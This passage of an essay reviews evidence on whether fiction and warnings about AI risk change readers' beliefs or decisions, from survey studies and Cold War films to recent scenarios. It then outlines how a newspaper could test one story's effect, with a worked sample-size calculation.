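Many critics object to language that makes AI sound human, such as saying that a model "thinks". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language affects readers. They gave Americans seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and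 after reading. Of the 900 participants, 815 remained after Hou and colleagues excluded those who did badly on a comprehension test. The 815 include people who read a fifth text, described below.

On 12 of 13 measures, the evidence favoured no difference between the differently worded versions, and on the other it was inconclusive. A single article that says a chatbot "wants" something therefore probably does little harm, although years of such articles might have an effect.

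The fifth text, which Hou and colleagues called "Doomsday", consisted of extracts from articles about catastrophic risks. After reading it, 97 people had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results are reported as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses fit the data. A change in opinion of AI's effect on society fitted the data about 147,000 times better than no change, and a change in confidence in testing fitted 37 times better. Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, but they don't directly measure how much opinions changed.

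The texts made these same readers gloomier about AI without clearly changing what they thought it would do. The readers did not change their minds about whether AI would replace human workers. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, even though a warning of catastrophe could be expected to have some effect on that belief.

A survey of AI experts came closer to testing a scenario. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) recruited 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and randomly assigned each of them one of four texts. One was from "Situational Awareness", an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner that Field chose for its vivid, emotional account of the near future. Two were other well-known warnings, and the last was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. The experts became slightly more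 concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and they responded in much the same way to all four texts. One expert complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", a false note that an absorbed reader might have missed.

The largest reported change followed a live event. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. A physicist, Greg Kestin, then put questions and counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 of about 180 audience members completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, if companies developed it largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

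The median rose more sharply, from 50% to 70%, but mostly because the form offered only seven ranges and the middle person moved up by one. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one the second time, and six gave a lower one. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

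The survey had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. People may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard for an hour, although the survey was anonymous. Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. Newcomers changed their views most, perhaps because the arguments were new to them or because they knew too little to argue back, but we can't tell which from the survey.

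None of these studies gave ordinary readers a story such as *AI 2027* and compared its effect with that of a plain statement of the same argument. They suggest that a warning can change some opinions within an hour, but they don't show whether plot and characters make the warning more persuasive.

### Stories that reached presidents and markets

Showing that a story changed a decision requires a record of the decision, evidence that the decision-maker had seen the story first, and a reason to think the decision would otherwise have been different. Most famous cases lack at least one of these.

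The best example is *WarGames*, whose crisis begins when a teenager breaks into a military computer. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David in June 1983, the weekend it opened. A few days later he asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether this could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. Reagan's question came from the plot, and the steps from film to directive are on record. But computer specialists already knew about the weakness, so the government would probably have acted eventually, though the film may have made it act sooner.

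In November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Reagan had seen it the month before and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Some people give the film part of the credit for the treaty he signed with the Soviet Union in 1987, which eliminated a whole class of missiles. The diary is good evidence of how he felt, but it also records his conclusion that America needed a deterrent, which was already his policy. By 1987 the Soviet Union also had a new leader who wanted a deal. This makes the film's influence on the treaty much harder to establish than the influence of *WarGames* on the directive.

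The US vice president says he read *AI 2027*. If he did, the scenario reached someone with power, but Gizmodo mentions no decision that followed from it.

The case that Citrini's essay had an effect is stronger. It appeared on Sunday 22 February 2026, and the next day the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points. DePorre (2026), a market columnist, called the essay the primary reason for the fall, while noting that its authors had clearly said it was not a prediction. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously suggested that self-published fiction had perhaps helped to cause a market fall for the first time. Another columnist, at TheStreet Pro, thought that fears about AI did more of the damage than the trouble over President Trump's tariffs, which the financial media had spent most of the day blaming.

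The essay probably contributed to Monday's fall in share prices, but nobody knows how much. The market was closed when the essay appeared, so Monday's prices reflected everything that had happened over the weekend. Shumer had also alarmed people earlier in the month. A better test would check whether shares in the kinds of business that suffer in the essay fell further than similar shares. Even that would measure selling rather than belief, since investors can sell because they expect others to. Some professionals certainly didn't believe the essay, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reported a rebuttal from a large trading firm within days.

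"Europe 2031" spread quickly among the people it was meant for. According to Science Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, it is 18,000 words long and was published on 11 June 2026. In the story, the European Union gives in after Washington demands control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chip makers depend on, and threatens to cut off Europe's access to computing power. The Parliament Magazine's *Europe’s doomsday AI scenario comes alive* called the scenario the talk of the town in Brussels technology circles. Gizmodo, citing *The Guardian*, reported that members of the European Parliament had read it and that it had informed unofficial talks between Britain and Germany.

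*Europe 2031* (2026) aimed "to shake the continent into action", so the right measure of its success is whether it changed decisions. Informing a diplomatic conversation is closer to changing a decision than being read by a vice president. But the story appeared around the time of a G7 meeting, when politicians might have been discussing Europe's dependence on American technology anyway. Better evidence would be a policy that changed after 11 June and an official's explanation of why it changed.

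Some scholars try to judge a story's influence from its text. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three manifestos about AI, one warning of extinction, one calling for faster development and one concerned with present harms. They argue that such narratives narrow the options governments consider. This is plausible, and a close reading shows which options each manifesto leaves out. But Oldenburg and Papyshev had no data on readers, so they couldn't show whether an official who read one stopped considering those options.

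### How to test one story

Suppose a newspaper is about to publish the story of Maureen, whose council automatically refuses every complaint, and wants to know how the story affects readers. It could run the following test for much less than the cost of a publicity campaign.

1. Choose the main question before anyone reads anything. It could be: "Out of 100 councils that refuse complaints automatically, how many will correct fewer wrong bills as a result?" This is more useful than asking whether AI is dangerous. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed arguments about AI from a popular podcast. Guests who disagreed about extinction or jobs seldom disagreed about present facts. They differed mostly over what will happen and what causes what, so those are the beliefs to measure.
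2. Ask the question about a week before the reading, mixed with questions on other subjects, so that readers are less likely to guess the purpose or remember their answers.
3. Give each reader one of three texts at random, all of the same length: the story, a plain report with the same facts and reasoning, or a story about something else. Comparing the two stories shows whether Maureen's changes beliefs at all. Comparing her story with the report shows whether plot and characters add anything. For a comparison of their own, Green and Brock rewrote their murder so that a clown blowing bubbles gives the girl a fit of giggles, and the average absorption score fell from 74 to 62.
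4. Ask the main question again straight after the reading, and then check comprehension. For example, why did the office appear to be meeting its target? People who read the story or the report should be able to answer that a refusal counted as an answer.
5. Offer a real choice to measure action. Readers could receive an extra £2 and decide whether to keep it or give it to a charity that helps people dispute bills.
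6. Ask the main question once more four weeks later, without mentioning the story. Some effects will have faded. Others may last because readers remember the claim and forget that it came from fiction.

The main analysis should include everyone, even readers who fail the comprehension check. Hou and colleagues excluded people who got fewer than seven of nine answers right, which removed 19% of one group that read about language models but only 3% of the Doomsday group. If one text is harder than another, such exclusions leave groups that already differed before reading, which random assignment is supposed to prevent. A second analysis can include only the people who understood what they read.

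This test shows whether beliefs change, but they may change for the worse. A fourth group could therefore read a version of Maureen's story with a serious error in it, where the billing office falls behind even though it can answer 2,000 letters a day and receives only 900. If these readers change their beliefs as much as the others, they are responding to Maureen and ignoring the argument. The organiser should explain the error to them after the last survey.

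### How many readers the test needs

The number of readers a study needs depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If people answer the main question with a number from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation is 25, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is five points. This small effect would move a typical reader from the middle of the control group to above 58% of it.

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does. These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations:

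readers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

For a difference of 0.2, that is 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04, or about 390.

| Difference to detect | Points on the 0–100 scale | Readers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1,570 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 390 |
| 0.3 | 7.5 | 175 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 63 |

Four groups of 390 come to 1,560 readers. If 30% of them don't answer the last survey, the organiser needs to start with about 560 per group to finish with 390. Surveying readers before they read the story can save money, because the analysis can then adjust for what each person already thought. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, about 200 readers per group give the same precision as 390 without the earlier answers.

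A study needs far more readers to compare a story's effects on different groups than to detect its overall effect. If the effect is 0.2 standard deviations larger for newcomers than for experts, detecting that difference takes about four times as many readers as detecting an overall effect of 0.2. Claims about small groups, such as keen science fiction fans or ten experts at a Harvard talk, therefore need more caution than claims about everyone in a study.

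### What a null result would mean

A null result is a difference between groups that is too small to distinguish from chance. It doesn't prove that the story had no effect, and how much it rules out depends on the margin of error. With 390 readers per group, the margin is about 0.14 standard deviations either way. If Maureen's story and the plain report differ by 0.02, the true difference probably lies between −0.12 and 0.16, which rules out the 0.2 the test was designed to detect. If they differ by 0.10, the result is still null, but the range is −0.04 to 0.24, so the true effect could be zero or more than 0.2.

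A small study like Field's survey of experts can rule out little. Only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 for each text. A comparison between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 0.6, although adjusting for earlier answers would reduce it. The survey might easily have missed a considerable effect of "Situational Awareness" on experts.

A questionnaire can also be too crude to detect a change. Hou and colleagues included their Doomsday text to guard against this. Its readers changed some of their answers, so the questions could evidently detect a shift in opinion, which makes the lack of one elsewhere more convincing. A newspaper could do the same by adding a text that has already changed readers' opinions in another study.

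An average can hide changes in opposite directions. If Maureen's story makes people who distrust councils more pessimistic and annoys council staff into defending the software, the two effects may cancel out. The organiser should look at how many people moved each way, as Kestin and Soares did, before concluding that the story had no effect.

The experiment pays people to read whichever version they receive, so it doesn't measure how many would choose to read each one. Even if the story and the report change beliefs equally, a novelist might be worth the cost, because many more people might choose to read about Maureen than about a billing office. To find out, the newspaper would have to publish both versions and count the readers who finish each one.

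For some stories, finding no change in readers' beliefs would be a success. "Europe 2031" and the Citrini essay both say that they are not predictions. If readers could explain the argument better afterwards but thought it no more or less likely, they would have accepted that disclaimer.
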